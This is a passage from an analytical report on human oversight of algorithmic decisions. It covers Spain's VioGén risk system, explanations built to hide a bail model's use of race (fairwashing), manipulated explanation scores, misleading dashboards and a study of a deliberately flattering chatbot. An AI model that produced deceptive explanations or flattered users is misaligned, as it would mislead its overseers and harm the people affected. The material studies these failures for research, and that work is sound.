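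Defenders of VioGén argue more broadly that it has made women safer. Repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, according to government figures, and López Ossorio believes there would be more killings without the system. Before it existed, a woman's protection depended heavily on the experience of the officer she met. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, considers VioGén among the best available. The improvement may well be real, but nobody can say how much of it is due to the risk calculation rather than the patrols, the follow-up calls and the 2004 law that led to them. Withholding the system from some women to find out would be unethical.

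### Why officers keep the automatic level

Police officers accept VioGén's risk level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. Officials gave the same figure ten years later. Eticas takes this as a sign that officers are delegating the decision. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on the subject, told reporters that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation.

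If so, this would be automation bias, mostly in the form of omissions. But the 95% acceptance rate doesn't establish that, because it depends on how often officers had reason to disagree. Suppose officers working alone would have chosen a higher level than VioGén's in 5% of cases, and they raised the level every time. They would accept 95% of its results without deferring to it at all. The acceptance rate would also be 95% if they would have chosen a higher level in 25% of cases but raised it in only 5%, and they would then have given up their own judgement in one case in five.

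The ban on lowering a level makes the figure even harder to interpret, because an officer who thinks a rating is too high must keep it, and the case counts as accepted. Officers can also influence the level through their answers. The current rules let them complete the form several times over up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. An officer who finds the level too low might decide on a second look that the man's jealousy was "extreme", and so get a higher level without overriding VioGén.

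Officers may also accept a level because of their workload. Raising it commits the police to more patrols and earlier reviews, and one police union says that in some places a single officer looks after more than 100 women. An officer with that many cases might leave a "low" rating unchanged without believing it.

In the BBC's 2025 article *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Medina says that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén affects the decisions of police or courts. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people should state their own decision before seeing the system's. Comparing their decisions before and after would also show how often the system changes them. Rosbach and colleagues counted the pathologists' reversals this way.

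In individual cases, people have used the risk level as a reason not to act. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

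VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in January 2022. She got a restraining order, but her husband ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after she went to the police.

The judge and the lawyer had not filled in the form and knew the level by its name, so they had less chance than the interviewing officer to notice what it left out. It is unclear how often this happens. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that VioGén is only one factor in her decisions and that she sometimes grants orders to women at the two lowest levels.

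Women who are told their risk level also act on it. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system and found that 35% had not been told their level, though on its summary page it reports that only 35% had. Officers must now tell each woman her level, the main reasons for it and the dangers she faces. The reasons matter because a woman who hears only "low" might decide that she no longer needs to change the locks.

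### The end of "no apreciado"

In January 2025 the ministry announced that it would abolish the lowest level, leaving four. The new rules took effect that year on June 30 according to the instruction, or July 1 according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (2025), a notice about police training.

The Ministerio del Interior comes close to admitting that the name was misleading. It writes that the change removes an "apparent discordance" between observing no risk and what happened later, since some of these cases led to assaults that could be serious. It also wants the levels to match the risk more closely. Victims' organisations had asked for more, telling AlgorithmWatch in 2020 that even "low" should not be an option, because victims are in great danger when they report a man.

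The new definition of "low" partly supports them. The level now represents the risk expected for an average woman in a population of victims, taking some additional risk factors into account. The wording is unclear, but if "average" is meant literally, "low" describes a group in which about one woman in seven reports further violence.

Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) reports 104,770 active cases on October 31, 2025, four months after the change. Of these, 89,006 were rated low risk, 14,753 medium, 988 high and 23 extreme. The low level held 85% of cases, close to the combined share of the two lowest levels before the change (87% in 2021 and 83% in 2024). Most women who would previously have been rated "unappreciated" are probably now rated "low".

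If the earlier rates of further harm still apply, the merged group's rate would be about 11%, or one woman in nine. "Low" describes that better than "negligible". But the merger also hides a real difference, because the old levels separated women with a rate of 8% from women with a rate of 14%. The ministry does divide the new low level in two for follow-up, but by whether court measures are in force, not by score. Publishing the rate beside each level would have corrected the misleading label while keeping the two groups separate.

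It is still unknown whether the new name has changed what officers do. The October statistics give the number of cases at each level but not how often officers raised a rating. The ministry could use its own records to compare how often officers raised the rating before and after the change for women whose scores would have put them at the old lowest level. Other rules changed at the same time, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would show how officers responded to similar scores under two different names.

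## Bail decisions: how the feature names in an explanation change trust

A risk level such as "low" gives a police officer or a judge a model's conclusion but not the reasons for it. Developers often add an explanation, a short account of the features (input variables) behind the result. People can then reject a model that relies on something it shouldn't, such as race. But this works only if the explanation names the features the model actually uses.

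In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that law students would object to, and described it to them in several ways. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, which may be months away, or must wait in jail. By law, the judge should release only people who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each defendant and a record of whether the person had fled or committed a new crime.

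### A model built to be distrusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity with them. The students marked which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. They clearly favored leaving out race and gender, and they most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

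The researchers then did the opposite, with a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. One of its rules rated African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was right on about 83% of cases held back for testing.

Next, the researchers generated three explanations of the model. Each was a set of if-then rules that imitated the model's predictions but didn't necessarily use the same features. The researchers could choose which features the rules had to include or avoid. The most favorable version classified a defendant charged with a felony as risky if he had missed a court date before and had at least one earlier arrest.

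Forty-one of the students took part in the main study. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and asked whether they would trust the model "enough to deploy it".

| What the students saw | Race and gender named | Jail terms and missed court dates named | Predictions matched | Would deploy |
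|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Neutral explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Mixed explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Favorable explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Students who saw the favorable explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as students who saw its actual rules.

The ratio is imprecise because the groups seem to have been small. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give the size of each group, but the percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 7 out of 10, 1 out of 10 and 8 out of 9, which adds up to 40 and leaves one student unaccounted for. If those numbers are right, a second "yes" among the 11 who saw the real rules would have cut the ratio to 4.9. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed less than once in 1,000 experiments.

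On the same numbers, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender would have deployed the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who did not. Naming jail terms and missed court dates made much less difference. It did not make students more willing to deploy the model when race and gender were also named, and when they were absent it raised the share from 70% to 88%, a difference of one or two people. The reasons students wrote down also depended mainly on whether they had seen race and gender.

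### Why fidelity does not check the names

The usual way to test an explanation is to measure its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the model:

fidelity = 1 − expected disagreement between explanation and model

For yes-or-no predictions, the expected disagreement is the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give different answers. All the explanations in the bail study had a fidelity above 97%, but fidelity compares only the answers. Two sets of rules can give the same answers for different reasons, so an explanation with high fidelity can still misdescribe how the model decides.

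Suppose a model rates everyone in racial group A as risky and everyone in group B as not risky. A judge is told that the model uses earlier jail terms. Of the 100 defendants in the data, everyone in group A happens to have been to jail before, and nobody in group B has.

| Defendants | Group | Earlier jail term | Model, using race | Explanation, using jail terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | Yes | Risky | Risky |
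| 50 | B | No | Not risky | Not risky |
| 0 | A | No | Risky | Not risky |
| 0 | B | Yes | Not risky | Risky |

The explanation has 100% fidelity because it matches all 100 of the model's predictions, but it names a feature the model never uses. An explanation that named race would also score 100%. Only people in the bottom two rows could show which explanation is right, and the table has no people in those rows. The lamp at Three Mile Island had the same weakness, because it matched the valve's position until the valve stuck.

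Suppose there is one defendant in each of the bottom two rows and 98 in the rows above. Fidelity falls to 98%, about the level in the bail study. The two defendants in the missing 2% are the only evidence of what the model is doing, yet that gap is easy to dismiss as a small loss of accuracy. One of the two has never been to jail, and the model rates him as risky because of his race.

Fidelity can also be high just because one answer is common. If a model rated 5% of defendants as risky, an explanation that rated everyone as not risky would match the model on 95% of defendants.

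Lakkaraju and Bastani prove two theorems about this. The simpler one is that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still lead people to approve a model they would reject if they saw its rules. Their proof uses a version of the table with continuous numbers, in which an approved feature *x*₁ and a prohibited feature *x*₂ always have the same value. The model predicts "yes" when *x*₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation predicts "yes" when *x*₁ ≥ 0, so their predictions always match.

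Real features rarely overlap so neatly, so the other theorem allows for partial overlap. Imagine a substitute model that uses the features people want, avoids the ones they prohibit, and otherwise copies the original as closely as possible. Let *r* be the share of cases on which the substitute and the original differ. Let *d* be the share on which the original differs from its best explanation of any kind, and let *a* be the extra disagreement that comes from explaining the substitute without any prohibited names. Then there is an explanation with only acceptable names for which

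disagreement with the original model ≤ *d* + 2*r* + *a*

If *d* is 1%, *r* is 0.5% and *a* is 0, the acceptable-looking explanation has a fidelity of at least 98%. Anyone who trusts explanations with fidelity above 97% would accept it. The proof adds up disagreements. An explanation can differ from the original only where it differs from the substitute or where the substitute differs from the original. The proof goes from the original to the substitute and back, so *r* counts twice.

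The result therefore depends on *r*, that is, on how well the permitted features can stand in for the prohibited ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani give the example of zip code, which can reveal a lot about race. Each additional feature is another possible stand-in, so misleading explanations should be easier to build for models with many inputs.

Explanations can also mislead on data other than the bail data. Fairwashing means using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) tested this on four other data sets. On each, it was possible to build an explanation that showed less than half of the model's unfairness. Fidelity stayed above 81% on one data set and at 90% or more on the other three.

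Wrong names can also make a model look worse than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how the news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the tool's scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than "explanations" because the first label is accurate. She mainly advises using models simple enough to read directly. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does.

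If a model is too complex to read, an auditor who can run it can change only the race in a defendant's file and see whether the prediction changes. This is a better test than fidelity, and it fills in the bottom rows of the table with artificial cases. Seeing the model's ordinary predictions isn't enough. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. Detection scores have a similar limit. They measure how well a label for a language model's feature predicts when that feature is active.

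### From approving a model to overriding it

The bail study is good evidence that feature names can change whether people say they would deploy a model. The rules differed in other ways too, but the reasons the students gave suggest that the names caused the change. The study is weaker evidence about oversight in practice, because the participants were law students rather than judges and their answers had no real consequences. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to mislead, so the results are little help in estimating how often ordinary explanations mislead people by accident. They also did not test other ways of raising trust, such as adding accurate but irrelevant information to a dashboard.

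The largest gap is that no student decided a bail case. A judge's opinion of a model might not predict how often the judge follows it. Later experiments have examined individual decisions, but with different tasks.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, of which 8 were right. One group saw no explanation, another saw job-related words such as "research" highlighted, and a third saw words associated with gender, such as "she" or "wife", highlighted. Both kinds of highlighting were truthful, because the researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed.

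People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related ones, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. The extra overrides did not clearly improve accuracy, which was 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. These differences are small enough to be chance. Participants who thought the AI was least fair overrode it 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who thought it was most fair. Both groups rejected good and bad advice in about the same proportion.

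The highlighted words did change whom the mistakes affected. Without highlighting, people mistook female professors for teachers more often than male professors, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. The gap did not shrink because people spotted the AI's errors, though someone who cares about equal treatment might still welcome the change.

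*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports more discouraging results for loans. In the study, 350 people predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. The model used gender in one version and the applicant's university in the other, where women's colleges acted as a stand-in for gender. The explanations accurately showed how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions.

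When the explanation listed gender, it helped people notice that the model was unfair. When it listed the university instead, it did not help, although the name was correct. An accurate name can therefore hide a problem if the reader doesn't know what the feature stands for. In both versions, people who saw explanations made less fair decisions than people who saw only the model's advice. Even when they noticed the model's bias, they followed it and predicted that fewer women would repay.

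This conflicts with the experiment on biographies, where gendered words led to more overrides, perhaps because "she" is obviously irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, while gender in the loan study was one bar on a chart among several bars for more sensible features. Extra information did help with the university model. After Goyal and colleagues told people that the model was biased and which colleges were mostly for women, those who also had explanations recognised the unfairness and predicted repayment for more women.

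The closest experiment to a case-by-case version of the bail study is in Li and Yin's 2024 paper, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They trained a model to predict how people respond to AI advice and its explanation, then used it to alter the importance scores beside each feature to push people towards biased decisions. They left the advice itself unchanged. In one task, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw altered scores had false alarms that were more unequally distributed between Black and white defendants than those who saw scores from two standard methods. They also rated the explanations as no less transparent or useful, so they gave no sign of noticing the changes.

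### Questioning the explanation

When an explanation leaves something out, an obvious remedy is to let people ask about it. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this remedy on the six students they had kept out of the main study. These students could explore different explanations of the same model with a tool that answers questions, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, close to the 9.1% among students who saw its real rules.

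This is encouraging, but one in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The students also had a tool that would give accurate answers to questions about race. A company that wanted to hide its model's use of race could restrict which questions people can ask as easily as it could choose the feature names.

A much larger study found that conversation did not prevent overreliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could look up explanations on a dashboard, and others could ask for them in a chat. The chat slightly improved people's understanding and raised their trust, but both groups clearly followed the AI too often when it was wrong. Using a large language model for the chat made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of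 explanatory depth, in which people who have received explanations think they understand a system better than they do.

The two results are compatible. The law students were deciding whether to approve a model with one serious flaw, which a single question about race would expose. The loan participants had to identify which advice was wrong, and a fluent answer about why the AI gave its advice could make wrong advice more convincing.

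Showing people an argument against the AI seems to work better. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, gave 178 people 20 hotel reviews and asked which were fake. The AI was wrong about 8 of them. People followed its wrong answers less often when they also saw another model's opposite answer and reasons, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. Seeing evidence for and against from a single model helped less. This fits the NRC's rule after Three Mile Island about checking one instrument against another.

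The timing of explanations also matters. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), explanations of why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% if they appeared only when a person's trust was high. They helped less when they appeared every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

Disagreement of this kind would not have helped much with the bail model, because its explanations matched almost all of its predictions. They differed in the features they named. A student who saw the neutral, mixed and favorable explanations side by side would therefore have had good reason to doubt that any of them showed what the model used.

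## Dashboards that add accurate but irrelevant information

The students in the bail experiment trusted a bad model when its explanation named features that the model did not use. An auditor could in principle catch that, because the names were wrong. A dashboard whose labels are all correct can also mislead people if what it displays has no bearing on whether the model is any good. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this with a deliberately unfair model in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. "Trust junk" is material that makes people trust a model more without helping them judge it.

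### A two-feature model behind a full dashboard

The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the US bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass, ignoring grades, test scores and everything else in the data. The data covered 20,000 candidates from 1991 to 1997.

This model was right about 93.7% of candidates, which sounds impressive. But a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right about 94.8%. The two models disagree only about Black men, so the difference in accuracy must come from them. As shares of all candidates,

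Black men who passed − Black men who failed = 94.8% − 93.7% = 1.1%

More Black men passed than failed, so most of the model's predictions of failure were wrong. The dashboards that gave the model's accuracy left out the 94.8% figure, which would have put that accuracy in context.

Correll and colleagues asked 83 people recruited online to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass, and randomly assigned each person to one of three dashboards. The smallest (28 people) showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. The medium one (27 people) added accuracy statistics. The full one (28 people) also had charts comparing the candidate's grades and other attributes with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

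All of this information was correct, but some of it was misleading. A chart of a candidate's grades suggests that the model uses grades. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

| | Two smaller dashboards | Full dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
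| Followed the model into error | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 | 34.2 |
| Trust in the model | 16.8 (smallest), 20.1 (medium) | 25.3 |

The difference in trust was statistically significant only between the smallest and the full dashboard. With the smallest dashboard, 12 of 28 people reported a possible problem with race or gender, and 8 said that important information was missing. Both numbers were lower in the other two groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and none identified it fully.

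Accuracy statistics alone did not clearly increase agreement, so the charts and the similar candidates probably caused most of the increase. Part of their effect may have been reasonable. About 95% of candidates passed, so most of the similar candidates would have passed too, and seeing their results could lead anyone to predict "pass" more often, which is what the model predicted for everyone except Black men. This would not explain why people also trusted the model more.

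The evidence about perceived fairness is weaker. Correll and colleagues asked four questions about it, and the groups differed significantly only on the one about race. The average rating on that question was 3.9 out of 7 with the smallest dashboard and 4.8 with each of the others. If the four questions were independent, at least one difference that large would appear by chance about one time in eight. The participants were lay people in small groups, with nothing at stake. A law school's admissions staff might examine the candidates more closely, or they might be too busy to do so.

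### Explanations with no information

The charts on the full dashboard at least contained facts about the candidate, whereas a placebic explanation has the form of a reason but carries no information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people at a library copier to let someone else go first. When the person had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". When the person had 20 pages, a real reason worked better than an empty one.

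In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of explanations on trust in a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described what the app calculated and how certain it was, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

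Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did 9 of the 10 given placebic explanations and all 10 given real ones. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group given real explanations.

The explanations may also have changed what people did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group that saw explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did. With groups of ten, this could be chance, and Eiband and colleagues did no statistical tests. One of the placebic explanations also promised the "best result" from the app's recommendation, so it was not quite empty. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded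 them more than the empty reason attached to it.

A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, one group got placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A second got what the researchers call actionable explanations, which gave a reason that people could apply to new cases, such as that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A third saw only the correct answers.

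| Explanations in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The actionable explanations led to significantly better answers than the placebic ones, which were no better than no explanation. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, so a user satisfaction survey would not have given a company any reason to prefer the useful explanations.

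Shymanski and colleagues found that people were about equally satisfied with the practice session whether they saw placebic explanations or none. The researchers had expected placebic explanations to please people more, as Langer's result suggests. The comparison is indirect because people who saw no explanations could not rate them. The earlier work that the researchers review is also mixed. In one experiment, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine.

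### When explanations reduce trust

Explanations can also make people trust a system less. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert asked people to sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, first alone and then with a classifier's answers on the screen. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw only the classifier's answer. Others also saw four highlighted words, either those that most influenced the answer or words picked at random. The analysis covered 286 people.

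The classifier's accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust, and no kind of highlighting increased trust. With the 76% classifier, faithful highlighting made no difference, but random highlighting lowered the average trust score from 2.6 to 2.2. With the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered the score. People sometimes notice that an explanation makes no sense, at least when they can compare it with a tweet they have just read. Correll's participants couldn't check in this way, because a chart of someone's grades makes sense whether or not the model uses grades.

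Later studies disagree about whether explanations raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding an explanation raised trust whether it took the form of rules, pictures or text. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, people given full explanations showed less trust than people given none. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complicated. Shorter explanations of why an agent chose one action over another did better. Extra material on a dashboard therefore doesn't always make people trust it more.

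Papenmeier and colleagues also measured behavior by counting how often people who had classified a tweet correctly changed their answer to match the classifier's mistake. For the 97% classifier, these results are almost the reverse of the trust scores.

| Highlighted words | Stated trust | Mistakes followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6% |
| Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| Random | 2.7 | 17% |

People who saw no highlighting reported the most trust in the classifier but were the least likely to follow it when it was wrong. This classifier made so few errors that each person had only one chance to follow one. If the nine groups were about the same size, the 36% represents about 11 people and the 6% about 2. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and want the measure validated.

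### What people say and what they do

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI at the right times. Ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot was and how far it tailored its answers. Between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving to rejecting after talking to it, whichever version they used. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics,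 but still used it heavily.

People can reasonably act differently from how they rate their trust. A student who distrusts a chatbot may still use it at midnight because no teacher is available, and an operator who trusts a monitor may still check every alert because the job requires it. People also rate a system as a whole, usually at the end, but decide whether to override it case by case. They may also be rating something else. Among Shymanski's participants, satisfaction with the practice session was more closely related to test performance than to the kind of explanation they had received.

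For safety, operators' behaviour matters more than their trust ratings, since an operator who distrusts a monitor but never overrides it offers no protection against its mistakes. Trust ratings are still worth collecting because they may help predict whether a hospital buys a system or whether its staff switch it off.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. By itself it doesn't show much about the advice's influence, because people may ignore the advice and still reach the same answer. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only cases in which someone's first answer differed from the advice. It is the share of those cases in which they changed their answer to match. A high switch fraction is good only if the advice is right.

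Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers again compare people's answers before and after the advice, but now in two situations:

| First answer | Advice | Person switches | Person doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Error corrected | Good advice wasted |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Bad advice resisted |

Each row has its own score. In the notation of *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), these are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

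RAIR = errors corrected / (errors corrected + good advice wasted)

RSR = bad advice resisted / (bad advice resisted + overreliance)

Someone who always follows the AI has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and these values are reversed for someone who never does. A person who switches to the AI's answer at random in a share *s* of disagreements averages an RAIR of *s* and an RSR of 1 − *s*. These add up to 1, and only a person who can tell good advice from bad will get a higher total.

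Unlike the pathologists' 7% rate of automation bias, RSR counts only cases where such an error was possible. It can't be calculated for Correll's dashboards, because participants saw the model's prediction before giving their only answer.

The loan experiment by He and colleagues compared a dashboard with a chat, and it shows why both scores are necessary. The AI was right about 70% of the applications.

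| Help with the AI's advice | Agreement | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Chat with set questions | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Chat with a language model | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

A fifth group, whose chat steered them towards their own reasons, did about as well as the dashboard group. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often and much less likely to resist bad advice. Accuracy hardly changed, because the extra errors roughly cancelled out the extra corrections. Every group did worse than they would have by simply copying the AI.

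Most of this would not have shown up in a survey. Explanations made the system seem more understandable and predictable, but the groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they thought it was or how much they said they trusted it.

In all four rows, RAIR and RSR add up to less than 1, which taken literally means that people switched more readily to bad advice than to good. This may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Each person judged only ten applications, so some would never have faced one of the two situations. If the researchers scored those people as zero, the averages would be too low. The fall in RSR is more reliable because the same problem would affect every group.

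Explanations can also improve results without improving people's judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ between right and wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their score.

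These measures have limits when applied to safety monitor operators. They depend on the person's first answer, and an operator who waits for a light to come on may never form one. They also leave out cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

### An experiment on drone alerts

Checking alerts about attacks on drones is closer to operating a safety monitor than judging loans is. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning and split them into three equal groups. One group got no explanations, one got a dashboard, and one could chat with a language model. Everyone checked the same 20 verdicts from a drone cyberattack detector, which was right in 14 cases and wrong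 in 6.

Nguyen and colleagues found that agreement with the detector rose from 74% without explanations to 86% with the dashboard and 89% with the chat. In the same order, RAIR was 0.35, 0.50 and 0.48, RSR was 0.57, 0.29 and 0.11, and accuracy was 62%, 74% and 71%. They conclude that a fluent conversation may make people accept wrong verdicts without checking the evidence.

However, these figures are almost identical to the loan experiment's. For the three matching groups, all 15 standard deviations and 13 of the 15 averages are the same to two decimal places. Only the average accuracy of the dashboard and chat groups differs. All five test statistics are also the same, although the loan experiment compared five groups and had more than five times as many people.

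The test statistics don't fit the smaller sample. Both papers use the Kruskal–Wallis *H*, which measures how much groups differ and, for a given difference, grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. Based on the averages and standard deviations for agreement, *H* should be about 9 for the 57 people in the drone study and about 35 for the 306 in the loan experiment, but both papers report 33.66. Unless someone can explain the match, the drone figures should not count as a second piece of evidence that conversation makes people over-rely on an AI.

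The drone paper also reports ratings, which do not have this problem. The chat scored slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and almost the same for trust (4.23 against 4.20). With only 19 people in each group, these differences are too small to mean much. The participants also had experience with machine learning, but not necessarily with operating drones.

### A warning on a flattering chatbot

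If irrelevant information can increase trust, a relevant warning might reduce it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, after registering their predictions and analysis in advance. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life with a sycophantic, or flattering, chatbot that had instructions to treat their actions as reasonable and justified.

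One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest version said only that the chatbot was an AI. The next added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most severe also said that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest label had no detectable effect. The other two slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each group differed from the group without a label. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.

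| | Warning of flattery | Warning of flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The differences in trust are statistically significant, but the differences in the other two rows are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels could give a false sense of protection.

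That is a fair warning to legislators, who are considering such labels, but the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Falls of 0.11 in one rating and 0.09 in another are nearly the same, even if only one is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15. For the most severe label, the data rule out an improvement that large in people's intention to repair the conflict, but a fall that large in their belief that they were in the right is still possible, since the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02.

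The paper's measure of influence is also a set of ratings. Participants said whether they should apologise, for example, but nobody checked whether they did. Because everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, the experiment can't show how much influence a label could have removed, though earlier experiments had found that this kind of flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

The banner was accurate but had only a weak effect. It stayed the same for the whole conversation, so people could not use it to tell which replies were flattery and which were fair. It also did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings.

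### Information that bears on the decision

Some additions to a dashboard do help people decide. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats and harmless events. They each saw four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust (0 to 100) |
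|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI was | 65% | 54 |
| A short written reason | 71% | 63 |
| What would have changed the AI's verdict | 78% | 71 |
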